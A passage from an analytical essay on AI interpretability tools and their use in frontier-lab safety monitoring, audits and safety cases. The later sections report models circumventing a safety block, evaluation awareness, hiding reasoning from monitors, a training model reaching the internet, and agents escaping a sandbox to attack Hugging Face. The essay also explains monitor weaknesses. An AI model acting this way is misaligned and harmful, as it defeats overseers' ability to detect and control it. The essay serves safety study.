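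Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rely on those inputs differently. For example, if one training run produces a model that recognises a bus by its left half and another produces one that uses the right half, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one. Neighbouring image patches usually look alike, so this result limits heat maps meant to hold for every retrained version of a model, though it doesn't prevent a faithful map of one fixed model.

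### Comparing with an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

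The same mistake is easy to make with a large dictionary of features. Joseph and colleagues' SAE for CLIP had 49,152 features. If a researcher tested each one for a correlation with some label at the usual 5% threshold, about 2,460 would pass by chance even if none were related to the label. Standard corrections for multiple testing deal with this.

Other false findings survive those corrections because an untrained network isn't pure noise. Its weights are random, but information about the input still passes through it. Researchers can therefore run the same tool on many networks with random weights and compare the scores:

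p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + all random networks)

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, p is at least 1/21, or just under 0.05, even if none of them does as well as the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a text-only model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 versions with random weights at any layer. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, this means that at least five random networks matched the trained one at each layer. The random networks probably did this well because they still give each word its own vector, so the probes can learn on their own that "terrible" tends to appear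 in negative reviews. In a second test, on parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model beat the random ones, but by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

The sentiment probe showed that BERT's activations contain information about sentiment, but its accuracy was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent it. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and may have been too small for the test to detect.

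The paper also cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that heat maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomized, and Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained text models. For images, input × gradient could produce plausible heat maps even if the gradients were random. A bright bus on a dark road, for example, could still show up because its pixel values are large.

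Researchers can also randomise one part of a model. In an MLLM, they could keep the trained image encoder and connector but give the language model random weights. If a probe on the visual tokens in a middle layer of the language model were as accurate as before, its accuracy would reflect what the encoder had supplied. Beating a random network is still an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. A tool can pass it by giving better-looking explanations for a trained model than for an untrained one, and still be wrong about both.

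### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. If e is an explanation, its average error is:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

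D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error. If several tie, the researcher should report them all. In the invented XOR example, the two readings tied on the ordinary inputs, and adding a question about the patched run broke the tie.

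Extra questions help most when several mechanisms in a network can each produce the same answer. When a method allows too many explanations, as a very flexible probe does, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation it allows. They would also report how much the result varies between datasets and random seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAE features.

Under this proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers can see that choice. The proposal would be most useful for claims such as "this circuit identifies colours", where readers rarely learn how many other circuits would have passed the same test. It does not apply to exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for ideas to test.

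### Worst-case tests of learned features

Random controls and repeated training can show how a tool behaves on average. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead tried to prove how badly SAEs and transcoders could fail within a defined set of activations. They tested text models only, with sentences from Wikipedia articles and a target word that has many meanings. Suppose the sentence is "The children walked along the bank" and the target is "bank". They changed sentences in three ways:

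- A minor paraphrase replaces one earlier word with a synonym, as in "The kids walked along the bank".
- A medium paraphrase replaces all the earlier content words, as in "The kids strolled along the bank".
- For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

They recorded the activations for "bank" in each version and used the lowest and highest value of each coordinate to define a box. They then searched inside the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. The table shows the overlap between the 20 strongest features at that point and the original 20, measured as intersection over union (IoU) and averaged over layers.

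| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
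| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.78 means about 17 or 18. The transcoder was much steadier than the SAE for GPT-2, but the SAE was steadier for Gemma 2. The largest drops that Ladner and Althoff highlight, 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE. For Gemma 2's SAE, the worst-layer drops were 38% and 67%.

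These figures are probably too pessimistic about real paraphrases. If one version of the sentence gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the search can pick even though neither sentence produced them. Li and colleagues' synonym test avoided this problem by using real sentences.

### What the certificates guarantee

A search cannot rule out a case worse than those it finds. To rule one out, Ladner and Althoff used software that calculates limits for the whole box at once. Suppose a feature's score is 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The score must then lie between 1.2 and 1.8, so the feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach 1.2.

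They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model if, for every activation vector H in the box:

largest value of |Hᵢ − SAE(H)ᵢ| over all positions i ≤ δ

A transcoder's output is compared with the output of the MLP block it imitates. The true gap is the smallest δ that bounds the difference. The software proves an upper limit on this gap, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. For GPT-2's SAE, the proven upper limit was below 1 at layer 1, but both limits rose in later layers, so the growth in the gap isn't only the result of a loose upper limit.

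Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the range of errors possible within the box. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9. But the median limit was still about 50, and the limit was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. When each activation could vary by only 0.01, retraining raised the median limit from 11.0 to 30.4. Retraining therefore probably reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences by more than the slight loss that Ladner and Althoff describe.

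Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could not prove that more than 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would stay. More may stay in practice, because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones. They suggest that the model itself is unstable, since its top prediction for the next word changed on 21% of minor paraphrases. This could reasonably explain part of the result, because a faithful SAE should reflect such changes. But the artificial points in the box and the overly wide ranges could also explain much of it, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

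A small δ means that the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, but its feature labels could still all be wrong. Ladner and Althoff add that an SAE may have no feature for an unsafe concept. Their guarantee also covers only one layer and one box at a time. A paraphrase they didn't sample may fall outside the box, and the boxes are still too small to link the layers into a proof for the whole model.

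### What a certificate for images would need

The set of allowed changes is easier to define for faint image noise than for paraphrases. If each colour value may change by at most 4 steps out of 255, the possible images form a box with exact boundaries. Shifts, rotations and compression are harder to describe, and realistic edits, such as turning a red bus blue, have no simple mathematical limit.

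The software would then have to calculate the range of activations that the whole box of allowed images could produce at each layer. LLaVA-1.5 takes in 338,688 colour values per image, and its image encoder mixes information between 576 patches before the language model combines the result with the question. The calculated ranges at each layer include some activations that no allowed image can produce, and the next layer widens them further. Ladner and Althoff report that this already makes the ranges too wide in text models. In Qwen3-VL, where the image enters the language model at four places, the software would also have to track which changes occur together. Otherwise it would combine a bright version of the image at one entry point with a dark version at another.

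As in the stability tests on heat maps, the model's answer would have to stay the same, and the certificate would have to prove this for the whole box, for example by showing that the lowest possible score for "red" is above the highest possible score for every other word. For an SAE, the certificate would also need a small δ for every visual token and a list of features that are certain to stay. The top-20 rule would work for heat maps too, with patches in place of features, but a gradient-based map would also need limits on the gradients.

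A certificate for an SAE on CLIP's image encoder would be an easier start, because it would leave out the language model and the question. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Hadad and colleagues (2026) that finds circuits with provable guarantees in vision models, so parts of the method already exist for images. For LLaVA-1.5, such a certificate would cover the encoder's output for one photograph and one size of change, but not how the language model uses that output.

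## Use in safety reports, audits and regulation

Companies that build large models already use two of these tools to decide whether a model is safe to release and how to monitor it afterwards. They read its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour and apply probes to its activations while it runs. Both tools appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report published with its flagship model, Astra, in September 2026.

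### Safety claims that depend on written reasoning

One of OpenAI's main claims is that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models write the next turn for each while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor then used the chain of thought to grade each turn's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol.

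OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Astra would get half as many flags as Sol if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor detected half as many cases.

Tests that count actions give the claim better support, because the counts do not depend on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In one test, a separate model had just blocked a command as unsafe. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning such as an access error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

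Test results could depend on whether the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in models, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Astra may have recognised the test in more samples without writing it down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short study were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

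### How much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures it by having the monitor, a second model, answer questions about what the first model did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the prompt, much like the planted cues in the chest X-ray study by Moll and colleagues, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

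When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but it remained in two tests. One of them uses health questions to measure the influence of a patient's opinion. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of that information. Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did, so a monitor reading only the chain of thought would have missed something the user could see.

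OpenAI reports scores for some tests with as few as three instances of the behaviour, and it attributes one apparent improvement mostly to two cases that the monitor got wrong on Sol. The average over all the tests is more reliable than the result of any one test.

A related measure is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this 0.3% of the time, which OpenAI considered reassuring. By September, the figures for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens were 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March figure is for longer texts of 10,000 characters, which are harder to control, so comparing it with the September figures exaggerates the rise. The comparison between Sol and Astra avoids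 this problem because it uses equal lengths.

The March study also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, made this kind of control much weaker. But in Astra, control increased during this training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A safety argument based on how earlier models responded to training would have been wrong about Astra, which is a good reason to repeat these measurements for every new model.

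Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on competition mathematics without letting them write out their reasoning. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when the model needs it to do the task, and this result means that Astra needs it for fewer tasks. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

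Some outside experts expect models' written reasoning to become less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times, so the model can compute more between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra than about later models from companies that take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but this does not address the experts' concern about later models.

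### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's activations in some higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the software pauses the reply for a separate check, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each one.

OpenAI also uses probes to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that starts with activation probes. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents can go through the whole transcript before the system alerts a person.

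The classifiers only need to detect a pattern that reliably accompanies harmful output. They can do this without showing why the model acted, and even if the model doesn't use the information they detect. It matters more whether the pattern still holds on new kinds of input. In Li and colleagues' study, changing one token affected simple probes much less than SAE features, which favours probes over lists of features for monitoring, at least for text.

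Anthropic has used internal evidence to support claims about thoughts that a model doesn't write down. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this evidence indicated that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts. It also showed that the model occasionally considered how a grader would score its work without writing this in its reasoning.

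If the 29% figure is roughly right, a reader of the chain of thought can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the figure depends on how well the internal signal represents that suspicion. A signal for artificial-looking scenarios in general would also be active in such transcripts. Even if the signal does represent the suspicion, the suspicion may not have changed the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the signal and rerun the scenarios.

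### What the image tests cover

The image tests in OpenAI's system card measure something narrower than its tests of written reasoning. OpenAI sent Astra disallowed requests that combined text and images, and scored whether the responses were safe. A virology test, in which some of the 322 questions include an image, measures accuracy. Neither result shows whether reasoning that mentions an image depended on that image.

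The monitorability tests that OpenAI discusses in most detail cover coding, health questions, encoded science questions and the use of software tools. Good results on these tests would not show how informative the reasoning is when the evidence is a photograph. Asadi and colleagues found that leading MLLMs described images they had not been given, and a monitor that saw only such a description would have no sign of the error. OpenAI's production monitor also receives the inputs, so in principle it could detect a missing or contradictory image. Researchers could easily test this by removing or swapping the image and counting how often the monitor detects that the reasoning no longer fits.

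### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. It also would not cover many tools that read X-rays, because a system that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device is not listed in Annex III. The 2026 Omnibus changed the Act's timetable for high-risk systems, which affects when people can rely on the right in practice.

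The organisation must explain what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This doesn't require a heat map or an account of the model's internal calculations. If a bank uses an MLLM to read scanned payslips and refuses a loan, it could use its own records to explain the first part, the model's role.

The second part is harder if the model's reading decided the case. The model's own rationale would be a poor basis for the explanation, because models often failed Ding and colleagues' editing test. The bank and the applicant also have opposing interests, and Bordt and colleagues expect convenient explanations in that situation. Changing the income on the payslip and running the model again would give the applicant better evidence, because it directly tests whether that figure mattered.

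An explanation can also fail by making people trust a wrong answer. A proper test would show one group the model's answers alone and another group the same answers with a heat map or rationale, then record how often each group accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Overall accuracy is not enough because it does not separate these two rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions by the reader |
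|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Answer with heat map | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

Readers make 82 correct decisions with or without the heat map, but they accept four more wrong answers when they have it. If those wrong answers are missed tumours, the heat map makes the system more dangerous without changing its overall score.

The human ratings in the studies by Pach and colleagues and by Moll and colleagues do not show whether explanations help people catch the model's mistakes.

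### Debugging and auditing

Debugging requires the least reliability from an explanation tool. A developer needs a lead that she can check, and a false lead only wastes her time. For example, Hasić and colleagues planted a marker in X-rays. EAGLE's maps barely located the marker, but its split of credit between image and text would have been enough to make a developer look through those X-rays. Joseph and colleagues' removal of SAE features that respond to writing is also useful as a repair, because a developer can check whether it worked by measuring accuracy on attacked and ordinary pictures, even if the features are labelled wrongly.

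An audit for a hidden tendency is much more demanding because the auditor may not know what to look for, and the developer may benefit from a clean report. Bareeva and colleagues showed that a developer can fake feature visualisations, so an auditor has to compare several kinds of evidence from the same model. A dictionary from a single training run is also a weak basis for an audit, because another run may produce different features.

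A good test of an audit method is whether auditors using it can tell a model with a planted tendency from one without. MultiViz would probably do badly on this test, because its explanations of Belsare and colleagues' two models were so similar.

Auditors also need access, which has been uneven. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two. Apollo compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. AISI found that on long simulated cyber tasks, the reasoning summaries available to ordinary software users were missing for up to 80% of the steps or outputs it expected. This matters to any auditor who must rely on those summaries.

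In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive model checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

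Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise to protect trade secrets, but it limits how useful the reports can be for interpretability, because readers often cannot judge a claim about a feature or circuit without the evidence.

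### One million requests

A monitor has to work on every request, and harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others.

| | Detection at 95% | Detection at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
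| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even at 95% detection, a person who checked every alarm would find about one harmful request per 106 alarms. In the second column, detection falls to 60% because users word their requests differently from the monitor's training examples. Misses rise from 5 to 40, but the total number of alarms falls only from 10,094 to 10,059. Ordinary variation between batches of one million requests would hide a change that small, so the operator would have to keep testing the monitor with newly worded harmful requests to notice the loss.

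A monitorability score can be high even with this many false alarms. OpenAI's score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. In its simplest form, the score is the product of the two, here 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94. Nearly all the alarms are false because harmful cases are so rare, and the score doesn't take that rarity into account.

A second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose a reviewer model reads the 10,094 alarms, passes on 98% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People would then receive about 93 real alarms and 100 false ones. The reviewer would wrongly dismiss about two real alarms, and it could not recover any request that the first monitor missed. Later checks are therefore most useful for reducing false alarms, while the number of missed cases depends mainly on the choice of first monitor.

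OpenAI warns that its external monitor for Astra may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's APIs, and for some requests through another it can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation.

### Arguing that something is absent

The hardest use is in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had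 introduced them.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports some of the September guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning and not deployment. They say developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. They also say the automated graders that reward a model during training should not see its chain of thought, because rewarding reassuring reasoning could teach the model to write it without behaving any better, which would make the reasoning more plausible but less faithful.

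Many claims in a safety case say that something is absent. Apollo will assess four at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first three depend partly on the fourth, because finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found the target had it been present.

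In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, none of Astra's 54,218 turns received the highest grade, level 4, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The limit this puts on the true rate depends on how many such cases the monitor catches. If it catches all of them, the rate is below about 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence. If it catches half, the limit is 1 in 9,000, and if it catches a tenth, 1 in 1,800. OpenAI cannot estimate the detection rate from real cases, because the monitor has only ever assigned level 4 in false alarms or artificial tests. The limit also applies only to work resembling those internal coding tasks. At 1 in 18,000, a service with one million such tasks could have about 55 cases.

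Evidence from internal states has the same weakness. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature has to show that the method would have found one if it existed, for example by testing it on models with planted deception. Ladner and Althoff's certificates cover too little of a model to show this.

Monitorability could also soon become part of regulation or industry standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how capable models may become. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

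Tying permission to monitorability would give companies a reason to preserve readable reasoning, which competition alone may not do. It would also encourage them to choose tests on which their models score well, so an outside body should write the tests, include some that use images, and run them all on the raw chain of thought.

### One layer among several

The best argument for using these tools is that other protections also fail. Business Today reports that in September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours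 before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after studying the attack. Neither case gives a detection rate or the number of false alarms. But a tool that isn't perfectly faithful can still raise useful alarms, since a person can check what the model did.

OpenAI presents monitoring as an additional layer of protection and the model's own alignment as the main one. A layer adds less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Two monitors that each miss 40 of the 100 harmful requests would together miss 16 if their failures were unrelated, but all 40 if they missed the same ones. Reviewer models and investigating agents that read the same uninformative chain of thought are likely to fail together. An activation probe uses a different source of information, which is a good reason to include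 one even if it is no more accurate.

The argument against relying on these tools at all is that their errors are least well known where the stakes are highest. When a dangerous tendency is rare, there are few examples on which to test a monitor, and a clean result may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. On this view, companies should instead restrict what a model can do and count what it actually does, neither of which requires an explanation. OpenAI, for example, already trains its frontier models without live internet access.

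This argument is a convincing reason not to treat a clean result as permission to release a model, but a weaker reason to switch the monitors off. In the September incident, a restriction failed and a monitor detected the failure, though the alert may have been based only on the record of the model's actions, not on its reasoning or activations. OpenAI could find out by replaying the incident with the chain of thought and the probes removed and checking whether the alert still arrives in time.
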